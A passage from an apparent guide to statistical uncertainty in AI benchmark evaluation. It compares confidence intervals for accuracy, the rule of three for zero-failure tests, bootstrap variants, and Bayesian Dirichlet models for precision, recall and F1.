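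Bowyer and colleagues also ran the experiment with true accuracies drawn from three other distributions, centred on 17%, 50% and 83%, while still assuming a uniform prior in the analysis. The Bayesian intervals were too wide on small tests. With three questions and a true accuracy of 50%, for example, all four possible credible intervals contain 50%, so coverage is 100% instead of 95%. The problem shrank fairly quickly with more data. The results were much the same when they fixed the true accuracy at 50%, 80% or 95% and simulated 3,000 tests for each. Overall, they report that Bayesian coverage generally did not fall below Gaussian coverage.

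These checks leave out accuracies very close to 0 or 100%, where the standard credible interval can fail completely. Even after 20 right answers out of 20, its upper limit is 99.88%, so on a 20-question test the interval will never contain a true accuracy of 99.9%, and coverage is zero. Extending the upper limit to 100% when the score is perfect, and the lower limit to 0 when the score is zero, fixes this. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, apply the same fix to a similar Bayesian interval for the same reason.

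### Average coverage and coverage at one accuracy

A method with 95% coverage on average could have 95% coverage for every system, or 99% for some and 80% for others, so an evaluator can't infer the coverage for a particular system from the average. The classical definition of a 95% confidence interval requires at least 95% coverage at every possible accuracy. Of the four methods here, only Clopper–Pearson meets that requirement.

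Brown and colleagues calculated the exact coverage of the Gaussian interval and found that a small change in the true accuracy can change it sharply. In their example, restated as accuracy on 100 questions, a nominal 95% interval has 95.2% coverage if the true accuracy is 89.4%, but only 91.1% if it is 89.3%. This happens because there are only 101 possible scores, each with one fixed interval. The interval for a score of 94 has a lower limit of 89.35%, so it contains 89.4% but not 89.3%. At either accuracy, a system scores 94 on about 4% of tests, and those tests count toward coverage only at 89.4%.

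Adding questions doesn't always improve coverage. With a true accuracy of 50%, coverage is 95.1% on 17 questions but 91.9% on 40. With a true accuracy of 99.5%, coverage rises slowly to 94.5% on 591 questions, then drops to 79.2% on 592. It drops because, at 592 questions, the interval for a test with exactly one error lies entirely above 99.5%, and about 15% of tests have exactly one error.

This table gives the exact coverage of nominal 95% intervals on 100 questions:

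| True accuracy | Gaussian | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| 80% | 93% | 94% | 97% |
| 90% | 93% | 94% | 96% |
| 95% | 88% | 97% | 98% |
| 99% | 63% | 92% | 98% |
| 99.9% | 10% | 90% | over 99% |

The uniform-prior credible interval has the same coverage as the Wilson interval in all six rows. Even with these better methods, coverage drops when the true accuracy is near 0 or 100%. A system with a true accuracy of 99.83% makes at least one error on 100 questions about 16% of the time, and then the Wilson interval lies entirely below its true accuracy. Brown and colleagues show that these drops, to about 84%, occur at any test size, but move closer to 0 and 100% accuracy as the test grows. They also give modified limits that remove the drops.

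Arawjo ran a similar comparison in 2026, using fixed accuracies rather than ones drawn from the Bayesian method's prior. He used 12 success rates from 2% to 98%, many of them extreme. Averaged over these, the Gaussian interval had 69% coverage with 15 items and 91% with 100, while the Wilson interval stayed between 95% and 96%. In the worst single combination of success rate and test size, coverage was 17% for the Gaussian interval, 81% for a Bayesian one, 91% for Wilson and 95% for Clopper–Pearson. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees its coverage by being wider, averaging 23 points compared with 21 for Wilson.

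Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results and treated each full benchmark's score as the truth. Here the Gaussian interval did better, with 85% coverage at 15 items and 95% at 100. Real benchmark scores are often in the middle of the scale, where the Gaussian interval has few problems. He recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong scoring. A Bayesian interval with a different prior (the Jeffreys prior, described below) performed about equally well, but he prefers a frequentist method for consistency.

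An interval's coverage can be near-nominal on average but well below nominal for particular success rates. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), which evaluates agents that operate computers, adopts the Wilson interval and describes its coverage as near-nominal with as few as three attempts at a task. That is true on average, but if an agent's true success rate is 94%, the interval contains that rate only when all three attempts succeed, which happens 83% of the time.

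### When is the Gaussian interval good enough?

The number of right answers or the number of wrong answers, whichever is smaller, matters more to the width of the interval than the total number of questions, which is a poor guide.

Textbooks often say that the Gaussian interval is safe if the expected numbers of correct and incorrect answers are both at least 5, or both at least 10. Brown and colleagues found that these rules are too weak. On a large test, the Gaussian interval's coverage can be as low as 87% with at least five expected errors and 90.5% with at least ten, compared with 93.6% and 93.8% for the Wilson interval.

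A system that gets 800 of 1,000 questions right has a Gaussian interval of 77.5% to 82.5% and a Wilson interval of 77.4% to 82.4%, a difference too small to base a decision on. But if the system makes only five errors on the same 1,000 questions, the Gaussian interval for its error rate is 0.06% to 0.94%, and the Wilson interval is 0.21% to 1.17%.

The choice of interval method can also matter for a metric calculated on part of a test set, because that part may be small even when the whole set has thousands of texts. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, gives the example of a text classifier with 88% recall. If the test set has 300 positive cases, the Gaussian and Wilson limits differ by about half a percentage point. With 30 positive cases, the Gaussian interval is 76.3% to 99.6% and the Wilson interval is 71.9%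 to 95.5%.

How strongly to discourage the Gaussian interval is partly a matter of taste. Brown and colleagues think nobody should use it. Bowyer and colleagues accept it for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but deliberately don't name an exact cut-off, because the right one depends on the context. For a plain accuracy, the cut-off hardly matters, because the Wilson interval is one line of code and does at least as well on large tests. The Gaussian approach is more useful for scores that aren't simple counts of right answers, such as averages over several runs per question, because the Wilson formula doesn't apply to them directly.

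### How much does the prior matter?

The two usual "noninformative" priors are the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), and the *Jeffreys prior*, Beta(½, ½). The Jeffreys prior counts as one earlier answer, compared with two for the uniform prior, and puts more weight near 0 and 100%. An *informative* prior uses beliefs about the system. For example, an evaluator who expects about 80% accuracy, with as much confidence as ten earlier questions would give, could use Beta(8, 2).

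| Prior | 20 of 20: mean | 20 of 20: 95% interval | 80 of 100: 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 95% | 84% to 100% | 71% to 87% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 98% | 88% to 100% | 71% to 87% |
| Expects 80%, Beta(8, 2) | 93% | 82% to 99% | 72% to 87% |
| Expects 20%, Beta(2, 8) | 73% | 56% to 87% | 66% to 82% |

With 100 questions, the first three priors give nearly the same interval. With 20 questions and a perfect score, even the two noninformative priors give lower limits four points apart. The badly wrong prior still has a large effect at 100 questions because it counts as ten additional answers, eight of them wrong.

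Bowyer and colleagues recommend the uniform prior so that the benchmark results, rather than prior beliefs, determine the error bars. They acknowledge that a good informative prior would give tighter intervals, but the information needed to build one is typically unavailable or unreliable. The uniform prior seems like the right default for a published score, since readers may not share the developer's expectations. A team making an internal decision has more reason to use what it already knows, such as test results from an earlier version of the same system.

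### No failures in n trials

Safety tests often end with no failures. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026), a study of language models that claim protective abilities they don't have, ran 100 sessions per condition. In one condition, two of the models made no such claim in any session. The study reports 95% Wilson intervals, and for 0 out of 100 that interval runs from 0 to 3.7%, while the Gaussian interval would contain only zero.

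If the failure rate is f, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the *rule of three*, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 100 trials without a failure, the upper limit is about 3%. An evaluator needs about 300 such trials to show that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below one in 1,000. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses will complete a 100-trial test without a failure about 90% of the time.

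The rule gives a one-sided limit, with the whole 5% on the upper side. Two-sided 95% intervals leave 2.5% there, so their upper limits are slightly higher, at about 3.7/n for Clopper–Pearson and 3.8/n for Wilson. A report should state whether its limit is one-sided or two-sided.

After n clean trials, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate, but the number of failures in a new sample also varies by chance. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, call it incorrect to extend the rule to predict at most three failures in the next n trials. With a uniform prior and a large n, the probability of at most three is about 94%, so a 95% limit has to allow four.

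Within this section, the prior matters most when no failures are observed. After 100 clean trials, the 95th percentile of the failure rate is 2.9% with a uniform prior, close to the 3% given by the rule of three, but 1.9% with the Jeffreys prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that neither prior is really noninformative, since both give a 50% chance to failure rates above one half. They prefer an informative prior.

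In their example, a new contrast agent for medical scans caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the reaction rate. But the old agent caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients, so they choose a prior with that mean and a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.75%. The 95th percentile of the posterior is then 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three limit.

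Most of that improvement comes from the prior, because 167 patients are too few to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%. The prior is reasonable if the new agent is similar to the old one. For a new AI system, a safety test may be meant to check that similarity, and a developer has an incentive to be optimistic. An evaluator who uses an informative prior should also report the limit calculated without it.

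Winkler and colleagues also warn against using the upper limit in further calculations. The newborn daughter of one of them, Smith, tested positive for a metabolic disorder that affects one in 250,000 newborns. The screening programme had until then produced about 13,000 correct negative results and no positives. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% if the rule-of-three limit was used as the false positive rate, and 5.3% if the posterior mean from their own prior was used instead. The supposedly cautious limit made the disorder look about a third as likely, because a higher false positive rate makes a positive result weaker evidence. They recommend using the whole posterior distribution, or its mean where the calculation needs a single probability.

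Finally, n has to count independent trials. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 prompts ten times each and sees no failures. The rule of three with n = 1,000 gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate. But if 2% of all such prompts cause a failure every time they are run, a sample of 100 prompts will contain none of them 13% of the time. For the failure rate on new prompts, the safe choice is n = 100, which gives a limit of 3%. That limit only applies to prompts like those in the test, and people trying to make a system fail will look for different ones.

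## When can the bootstrap be trusted?

The Wilson interval only works for the fraction of correct answers. Evaluators can use the *bootstrap* for almost any other score. It estimates how much a score varies by recomputing it on random resamples of the test results. Bootstrap intervals are usually accurate on large test sets, but they are often far too narrow on small tests with right-or-wrong scoring, and they have zero width when every answer is correct.

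### The percentile bootstrap

For a test set of n items, the simplest version works like this:

1. Draw n items at random from the test set, with replacement, so that some items appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute the metric on this resample.
3. Repeat both steps many times, say 10,000.
4. Sort the 10,000 values. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the limits of the 95% interval.

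The standard deviation of the 10,000 values is the *bootstrap standard error*.

Suppose a system gets 18 of 20 questions right. Each draw picks a right answer with probability 90%, so the number of right answers in a resample follows a binomial distribution. An evaluator can therefore calculate what infinitely many resamples would give:

| Score on the resample | Share of resamples |
|---|---|
| 70% or lower | 1.1% |
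| 75% | 3.2% |
| 80% | 9.0% |
| 85% | 19.0% |
| 90% | 28.5% |
| 95% | 27.0% |
| 100% | 12.2% |

The bootstrap percentile interval runs from 75% to 100%, while the Wilson interval for the same result runs from 70% to 97%. The bootstrap interval includes 100%, although a system that has made two errors can't have a true accuracy of 100%. Judged against the Wilson interval, its lower limit is also five points too high.

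### The test set as a stand-in for the population

An evaluator who could draw thousands of new test sets from the population could measure directly how much the score varies. With only one, they can use the bootstrap, which treats that test set as an estimate of the population and draws new test sets from it. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, calls this the plug-in principle. The textbook standard error also relies on this principle when it uses the observed score in place of the unknown true score, while the bootstrap replaces the whole population distribution with the observed one.

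The resampled scores centre on the observed score, so the bootstrap can't correct a lucky result. It can only estimate how far chance might move a score like this in either direction.

Most of the bootstrap's problems on small tests arise because it uses the sample in place of the population. If a system gets 20 out of 20, every resample is also 20 out of 20, and the interval is 100% to 100%. *Scoring What Matters* (2026), which covers methods for comparing language models, describes the opposite case, where a sample of zeros gives an interval from 0 to 0. That interval is right if the true value is zero and wrong otherwise. Intervals calculated from the known range of the scores keep some width in that case.

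Rare outcomes cause a similar problem. Suppose an agent deletes a user's files on one task in 200. A test of 100 tasks contains no such failure 61% of the time, and then no resample contains one either. If the test contains exactly one, about 37% of resamples leave it out. Hesterberg says the bootstrap fails altogether for the largest value in a sample. No resample can contain a value above the observed maximum, and about 63% of resamples have exactly that maximum, so an evaluator who wants an interval for an agent's worst outcome needs another method.

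The resamples also vary too little. Observed values lie closer to their own average than to the population's average, so their variance is on average only (n − 1)/n times the population variance, and resampling from them reproduces this shortfall. With ten items, the variance is 10% too small and the standard error about 5% too small. Unlike the usual *t* interval, the percentile interval is also not widened to account for error in the estimated spread. For normally distributed scores, the two effects together make a nominal 95% interval miss on each side about 4.8% of the time with ten items and 3.6% with 20, instead of the intended 2.5%.

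The shortfall is worse if an evaluator resamples separately within small groups, because n is then the size of the group. Hesterberg describes a British government survey of welfare fraud that had two people in each group. Resampling within those groups would have made the bootstrap standard errors 29% too small, however many groups there were. Standard errors will also be too small if an evaluator resamples within the categories of a benchmark that has only two or three problems per category.

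### Why more resamples don't help

A bootstrap interval depends on both the random choice of test items and the random choice of resamples. Adding resamples reduces only the randomness from resampling. With 18 correct answers out of 20, the interval would still run from 75% to 100% even with infinitely many resamples. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 resamples for every interval in their simulations, but coverage on small tests was still too low.

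*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) reports intervals from 10,000 resamples. It explains that the number of resamples affects only the precision of the estimated percentiles, and warns that the intervals are wider for its smaller test sets, such as one with 45 questions.

Using enough resamples still matters, because two people who analyse the same data should get the same answer. Bradley Efron, who invented the bootstrap, suggested in 1993 that 1,000 were enough for an interval. Now that computers are faster, Hesterberg recommends 10,000 for routine use and more when a conclusion is borderline. If the resampled scores are roughly normal, the random error in each limit of the interval is about 12% of a standard error with 500 resamples and under 3% with 10,000.

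Resamples can also be larger than the test set. Drawing 80 items at a time from a 20-item test shows roughly how wide the interval from an 80-item test would be, which is useful for planning. Reporting that interval as the result of the 20-item test would understate the uncertainty, because it is calculated as if the evaluator had four times as much data.

### Variants of the bootstrap

Statisticians have tried to fix the percentile interval since the 1980s. *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals* (DiCiccio and Efron, 1996) describes the aim as improving "by an order of magnitude" on the accuracy of the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with methods routine enough for very complicated problems. An order of magnitude here means that the error in coverage on each side shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. This result applies to large n, so we can infer little from it about a test with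 20 items.

The *bias-corrected and accelerated* bootstrap, or BCa, keeps the same resamples but reads off different percentiles. In place of the 2.5th and 97.5th, it uses

Φ[ b + (b + z) / (1 − a(b + z)) ], with z = −1.96 and z = +1.96

where Φ converts a position on the normal curve into a percentile. The bias term b depends on the share of resamples that score below the observed score, and is zero if that share is one half. The acceleration term a measures skew, which the evaluator estimates by leaving out each item in turn. With a and b both zero, the formula gives the ordinary percentiles.

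On a small right-or-wrong test, b is hard to determine. In the 20-question example, 32% of resamples score below 90% and 61% score 90% or below, so the direction of the correction depends on how the software counts resamples that score exactly 90%.

The *bootstrap-t* addresses a different weakness, which is that the standard error changes with the score. For each resample, the evaluator computes

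t = (resampled score − observed score) / standard error of the resample

and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of t. The interval runs from the observed score minus the upper percentile times the standard error to the observed score minus the lower percentile times the standard error. If the metric has no formula for its standard error, each resample needs its own set of resamples, so 10,000 resamples with 100 inside each come to about a million.

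In Hesterberg's simulations with strongly skewed data from an exponential distribution, the bootstrap-t was the best method. It needed 101 observations for the miss rate on each side to be within a tenth of the intended 2.5%, compared with 2,383 for the percentile bootstrap and 4,815 for the ordinary *t* interval. The bootstrap-t fails on right-or-wrong scores because a resample with only right answers has a standard error of zero, which makes *t* undefined. This happens in 12% of resamples in the 20-question example.

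The *smoothed bootstrap* adds a little random noise to every value it draws, which fills the gaps between the observed values. Hesterberg illustrates it with noise whose standard deviation is s/√n, where s is the sample standard deviation. The noise adds s²/n to the variance of the drawn values, raising it from s²(n − 1)/n to s².

The *Bayesian bootstrap* gives every item a positive random weight, with the weights summing to one, instead of drawing some items and leaving others out. For x right answers out of n, the weighted score follows Beta(x, n − x), which is the posterior from a prior equivalent to zero earlier answers. With 18 right out of 20, the 95% interval is 74% to 99%.

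All of these variants still give a zero-width interval after a perfect score, even the smoothed bootstrap, because its noise is proportional to the spread of the observed scores, which is then zero. Anglin proposes adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to the data before running the percentile bootstrap. A score of 20 out of 20 then gives an interval of 86% to 100%. In her simulations, with 10 to 250 items and true rates from 50% to 95%, coverage was consistently at or above 95%, and the intervals were no wider than those from BCa.

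The *reverse percentile* interval, sometimes labelled "basic", is best avoided. It flips the percentile interval around the observed score, which can produce impossible values. For 18 out of 20, it runs from 80% to 105%. Hesterberg also found its coverage "terrible".

### The evalstats simulations

The simulations in which Arawjo tested the Wilson interval also covered these bootstrap methods, apart from the last two. He used the results to choose the default methods in evalstats, his software package for analysing such evaluations. The simulated single-score tests had up to 100 items and three types of score:

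- Right-or-wrong scores, with 12 true success rates from 2% to 98%.
- Continuous scores between 0 and 1, with 14 distributions, including strongly skewed ones and ones where 70% of the scores are exactly 0 or exactly 1.
- Ratings from 1 to 5, with 13 distributions, including some where raters either love or hate the output.

He simulated 2,000 tests for each distribution and size, and counted how often the nominal 95% interval contained the true average. He also ran tests on real data, treating a full benchmark's average as the true one. These tests used results from 15 model-benchmark pairs, plus six other models run on up to nine benchmarks each.

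This table shows coverage for right-or-wrong scores, in percent:

| Method | Simulated, 15 items | Simulated, 50 items | Simulated, 100 items | Simulated, all sizes | Real, 15 items | Real, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 69.4 | 87.8 | 91.4 | 82.5 | 85.5 | 95.3 |
| BCa | 67.8 | 87.9 | 92.9 | 82.4 | 83.2 | 95.9 |
| Bootstrap-t | 59.8 | 77.2 | 87.5 | 74.5 | 73.2 | 95.5 |
| Smoothed | 72.2 | 89.8 | 94.2 | 84.9 | 87.6 | 96.5 |
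| Bayesian | 71.4 | 87.9 | 93.1 | 83.8 | 85.8 | 95.5 |
| Wilson | 95.6 | 95.2 | 94.6 | 95.3 | 96.1 | 96.2 |

In the simulated data, the percentile bootstrap's coverage is within one point of the Gaussian interval's at every size. They are close because, for a plain accuracy, the bootstrap standard error is the textbook formula, √[s(1 − s)/n], where s is now the observed score. A developer who switches from the Gaussian interval to the bootstrap for safety therefore gains almost nothing.

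Most of the bootstrap's shortfall in coverage at 15 items comes from zero-width intervals. With Arawjo's 12 success rates, about 27% of 15-item tests contain only right or only wrong answers, which produces a zero-width interval, and the percentile bootstrap interval misses the true rate in 31% of tests. Real benchmark scores are less extreme than these rates, so both the bootstrap and the Gaussian interval do better on them.

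The real-data figures may make every method look slightly better than it is. If Arawjo drew his subsets without replacement, 100 items could be a sizeable share of a smaller benchmark, which would reduce the sampling error, as the finite-population correction describes.

The bootstrap's problems are smaller for the other types of score. The comparison here is with the *logit-t interval*, a *t* interval calculated on the log-odds scale and converted back, so that it can't extend beyond the ends of the score's range.

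| Type of score | Percentile, 15 items | Percentile, 100 items | Logit-t, 15 items | Logit-t, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, simulated | 86.2 | 94.0 | 95.4 | 95.1 |
| Continuous, real | 91.6 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 97.0 |
| Ratings, simulated | 92.1 | 94.6 | 96.1 | 95.2 |

The averages include some bad cases, and for the worst combination of continuous distribution and test size, coverage was 37% for the percentile bootstrap and 90% for logit-t. Arawjo found no large benchmarks with ratings, so he has no real-data results for ratings.

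He recommends Wilson for right-or-wrong scores and logit-t for ratings and continuous scores. The smoothed bootstrap reaches 95% coverage on ratings, and on continuous scores from about 80 items, but he found that its intervals become too wide as tests grow, so it is a poor general choice. Overall, he advises against using bootstrap intervals below 100 items.

For right-or-wrong scores, the evidence for that advice is strong, and the Wilson interval is easier to compute. For ratings, the advice seems more like a preference, since the percentile bootstrap had 93.5% coverage with only 30 items. The simulations also cover only averages and differences between averages. An evaluator with 60 items and an unusual metric may have no formula, and a bootstrap interval that is somewhat too narrow is still better than none if the evaluator reports how it was computed.

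### Where the bootstrap does well

The same four steps work for a median, a ratio of two error rates or a score that combines accuracy with cost. Even evalstats resamples when a user weighs one metric against another, such as quality against response time.

The percentile interval also gives consistent answers when people express a metric on different scales. In a medical example from Hesterberg, people with high blood pressure were 2.1 times as likely as others to develop cardiovascular disease, with a percentile interval of 1.31 to 3.70. Taking logarithms first and converting back gives the same interval. The estimate plus or minus 1.96 bootstrap standard errors runs from 0.89 to 3.31, which includes 1, meaning no difference. The same method applied on the log scale and converted back gives 1.25 to 3.51, which excludes 1. An analyst using that method could choose the scale that gives the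 preferred conclusion, and could do the same when comparing two models' error rates.

The bootstrap works well on large test sets if the scores aren't too skewed. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) describes a tool for evaluations with up to millions of examples. The tool offers percentile and BCa bootstrap intervals, and Wilson intervals for accuracy. Mitra says BCa has better coverage than the percentile method. Arawjo's results show no such advantage for small right-or-wrong tests, but they don't contradict Mitra's claim for much larger ones.

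Resampling doesn't require all the data to be in one place. In a large dataset, the number of times an item appears in a resample approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1. Hesterberg describes how Google used this to study search queries spread over tens of thousands of machines. Each machine generated a user's random counts from that user's cookie, so all machines used the same counts for that user without exchanging data.

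To compare two systems, the evaluator can resample the items, keeping both systems' results on each item together. Suppose system A gets 80 of 100 questions right and system B gets 84, including 78 that both get right. Resampling the pairs gives a standard error of 2.8 points for the difference. Resampling each system's results separately gives 5.4 points, because it ignores that the two systems mostly succeed and fail on the same questions.

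Even with pairing, the bootstrap is unreliable on small samples. In Arawjo's simulated comparisons of right-or-wrong scores, the percentile interval for the difference had 63% coverage at 15 items and 89% at 100. On real data, coverage was 83% and 96%. For these scores he recommends the *Bonett–Price interval*, which adds one imaginary disagreement in each direction before applying a Gaussian formula. It averaged 98% coverage in the simulations. For paired continuous scores he again recommends logit-t, and for paired ratings a Bayesian interval based on a normal model.

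He also tried a realistic small case, with eight prompts for a model that sorts customer-support tickets. He scored all the prompts on 120 tickets and then repeatedly drew 20 of them. Percentile intervals for the difference between two prompts contained the difference on the full set 88% of the time, and BCa intervals 82%. Bonett–Price intervals, which he widened to allow for all 28 comparisons, were much safer but rarely showed a difference on 20 tickets. They ruled out the worst prompt in 3% of draws of 20 tickets, compared with 97% of draws of 80.

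### What to resample

Hesterberg's general rule is to resample in the same way as the data were drawn, while holding fixed anything that should stay fixed. When a system has answered each item several times, an evaluator can do this in different ways, and the resulting distributions mean different things:

- Drawing items, each with all its answers, gives a distribution for the population score. It already includes run-to-run variation, because that variation affects each item's average.
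- Keeping every item and drawing only from its answers gives a distribution for the fixed-benchmark score.
- Drawing items and then drawing again from each item's answers counts the run-to-run variation almost twice, so the interval for the population score is somewhat too wide when the items are independent.

If a system always solves the same 250 of 500 questions, resampling the questions gives a standard error of 2.2 points, while resampling its answers to each question gives zero.

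Resampling answers within each item underestimates the variance when there are few runs, because each item is then a very small group. With K runs, the variance is too small by the factor (K − 1)/K. The standard error is therefore 29% too small with two runs and 11% too small with five, no matter how many items the benchmark has. Multiplying the standard error by √[K/(K − 1)] corrects this. With a single run, every resample is identical to the original data, so the interval has zero width regardless of how consistent the system is.

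## How do precision, recall, F1 and the area under the ROC curve get distributions?

Precision, recall and F1 are calculated from the confusion matrix, so a distribution for its four cells gives a distribution for each metric. The area under the ROC curve depends on how a classifier ranks the cases, so it needs its own variance formula. When positive cases are rare, all four metrics are usually much less certain than accuracy, because each depends heavily on the few cases that are positive or predicted to be positive.

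Suppose a fraud detector checks 1,000 payments, 50 of them fraudulent:

| | Detector flags the payment | Detector lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 40 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) |
| Legitimate | 20 false positives (FP) | 930 true negatives (TN) |

Accuracy is 97%, precision 66.7%, recall 80% and F1 72.7%. The accuracy sounds excellent, but a detector that never flagged anything would reach 95%.

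### Random denominators

The denominator of accuracy is 1,000, which the evaluator fixed before the test. The denominator of recall is the number of fraudulent payments, which would vary from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 7. The denominator of precision is the number of flagged payments, which depends on both the detector and the sample. If a detector flags nothing, its precision is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

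This is easy to handle for precision or recall alone. Given that the sample contains 50 frauds, the number that the detector catches follows a binomial distribution with n = 50. The Wilson interval for recall is then 67.0% to 88.8%. For precision, with n = 60 flagged payments, it is 54.1% to 77.3%.

F1 is harder because precision and recall share the 40 true positives, so their errors are related. Putting both lower limits into the F1 formula, and then both upper limits, gives a range of 60% to 83%. This range is wider than necessary because precision and recall are unlikely to both be at their lower limits or both at their upper limits.

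### The Dirichlet model

The Bayesian approach treats the four cells together:

1. Each payment lands in one of four cells, with unknown probabilities that sum to 1. The four counts then follow a *multinomial distribution*, which extends the binomial to more than two outcomes. The probability of the observed table is proportional to θ_TP⁴⁰ × θ_FN¹⁰ × θ_FP²⁰ × θ_TN⁹³⁰, where each θ is the probability of one cell.
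2. The prior is a *Dirichlet distribution*, which extends the beta distribution in the same way. Its density is proportional to each θ raised to the power α − 1, all multiplied together. Setting every α to 1 makes all sets of four probabilities equally plausible.
3. Multiplying the prior by the probability of the data adds the exponents. The posterior is Dirichlet(41, 11, 21, 931), which is the observed table with one imaginary payment added to each cell.
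4. A computer draws many sets of four probabilities from this posterior and calculates the metric for each. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results are the limits of the 95% credible interval.

Precision and recall don't need step 4. Software can draw from a Dirichlet distribution by drawing four independent gamma variables, with shapes 41, 11, 21 and 931, and dividing each by their total. The total cancels out in TP / (TP + FP), leaving only the variables with shapes 41 and 21. A ratio of this kind follows a beta distribution, so precision follows Beta(41, 21). By the same argument, recall follows Beta(41, 11) and accuracy follows Beta(972, 32).

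F1 counts the true positives twice, so it doesn't follow a beta distribution, and evaluators usually sample it. There is a shortcut, though. Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, use the quantity

J = TP / (TP + FP + FN), for which F1 = 2J / (1 + J)

J is the share of true positives among all cases that are either positive or flagged, here 40 of 70. Under the Dirichlet posterior, J follows Beta(41, 32), with a 95% interval of 44.7% to 67.3%. F1 always rises with J, so converting these two limits gives exact limits for F1.

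| Metric | Point estimate | 95% credible interval | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.0% | 95.6% to 97.8% | 2.2 |
| Precision | 66.7% | 54.0% to 77.3% | 23.3 |
| Recall | 80.0% | 66.9% to 88.7% | 21.8 |
| F1 | 72.7% | 61.8% to 80.4% | 18.6 |

The interval for precision is more than ten times as wide as the one for accuracy, although both come from the same 1,000 payments. Adding 9,000 legitimate payments that the detector correctly let through would narrow the accuracy interval further but wouldn't change the other three, because their formulas don't use true negatives.

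A narrower interval requires more labeled cases. According to a table by Anglin, a 95% interval of plus or minus five points around a recall of 80% takes about 245 positive cases. If 5% of payments are fraudulent, the evaluator has to label about 4,900 payments to find that many.

### How the method developed

Researchers in information retrieval published posterior distributions for precision, recall and F1 in 2005. In 2010, Kay Brodersen and colleagues applied the idea to *balanced accuracy*, the average of recall and the true negative rate TN / (TN + FP). The MathWorks page for their software, *Computing the posterior balanced accuracy* (2010), explains that ordinary accuracy is too optimistic when a biased classifier is tested on an imbalanced dataset. A detector that never flags anything has a balanced accuracy of 50%. The fraud detector's balanced accuracy is 88.9%, with a credible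 interval of 82.3% to 93.3%. This average does not follow a beta distribution, so sampling is useful here.

*A Bayesian interpretation of the confusion matrix* (Caelen, 2017) models the whole matrix with one Dirichlet distribution, so any metric calculated from the matrix gets a distribution too. Caelen used the posterior probabilities to simulate new confusion matrices of the original size, then calculated each metric on those. *Classifier uncertainty* (Tötsch and Hoffmann, 2021) identified this as a mistake. The simulation adds a second round of sampling error, which is avoided by calculating each metric directly from the posterior probabilities. For the fraud detector, the added error would make the distribution of precision about 1.4 times as wide.

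The error is easiest to see with a test of one case, which the classifier gets right. Every simulated matrix also holds one case, so its accuracy is either 0% or 100%. But the true accuracy can't be 0%, because the classifier has already been right once. Tötsch and Hoffmann still consider the simulated matrices useful for predicting what another laboratory would report if it tested the same classifier on a new sample of the same size.

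Their own model has separate uniform priors for recall, the true negative rate and the share of positives. It gives nearly the same posterior as Caelen's model, because Caelen's uniform Dirichlet prior also implies uniform priors for recall and the true negative rate, and differs only in implying a Beta(2, 2) prior for the share of positives.

Tötsch and Hoffmann re-examined 24 published classifiers from chemistry, biology and medicine, with test sets of 8 to 350 cases. Only one had been published with confidence intervals. The 95% credible intervals for recall and the true negative rate were often more than 20 percentage points wide, and some were more than 60. Four classifiers had a considerable chance of being worse than random guessing, though the developers of three of these had already ranked them below another classifier.

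One of the 24 methods predicts whether a cocaine sample is of high purity, which courts in some countries may treat as evidence of intent to traffic. On 34 samples, it produced 26 true positives, no false negatives, two false positives and six true negatives. These figures imply a true negative rate of 75%, but the credible interval runs from 43% to 95%. If the actual rate is near the bottom of that range, the method would label more than half of low-purity samples as high-purity.

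This collection from around 2020 isn't a representative sample, because Tötsch and Hoffmann found the classifiers through a Google image search for confusion matrices and kept only those with fewer than 500 test cases. More recent evidence is also informal. In 2026, Anglin searched a psychology database for peer-reviewed articles that used language models and reported either F1 or both precision and recall. Fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty for these metrics. That is much better than the one in 24 in the earlier collection, although the two searches covered different fields.

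Lovell, Capra and colleagues (2022), in *Never Mind the Metrics—What About the Uncertainty?*, replaced sampling with exact calculation. A test of 100 cases can produce only 176,851 different confusion matrices, and fewer if the number of positives is fixed. A computer can therefore calculate the probability of each matrix and add up the probabilities of those that give the same value of the metric. Their interactive charts show the resulting distributions for F1, balanced accuracy and other metrics. These distributions cover the values to expect on a new test set, so they are wider than the posterior for the true value. They argue that the uncertainty can easily be larger than the differences between classifiers that researchers compete over, and that only more and better data will reduce it, not a better choice of metric.

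### The delta method

There is also a Gaussian interval for F1. The *delta method* finds the standard error of a curved function by treating it as a straight line near the observed value. For F1 it takes three steps:

1. J is an ordinary proportion, 40 of 70, so its standard error is √(0.571 × 0.429 / 70) = 5.9 points.
2. The slope of F1 = 2J / (1 + J) is 2 / (1 + J)², which is 0.81 at the observed J. A small change in J therefore changes F1 by 0.81 times as much.
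3. The standard error of F1 is 0.81 × 5.9 = 4.8 points.

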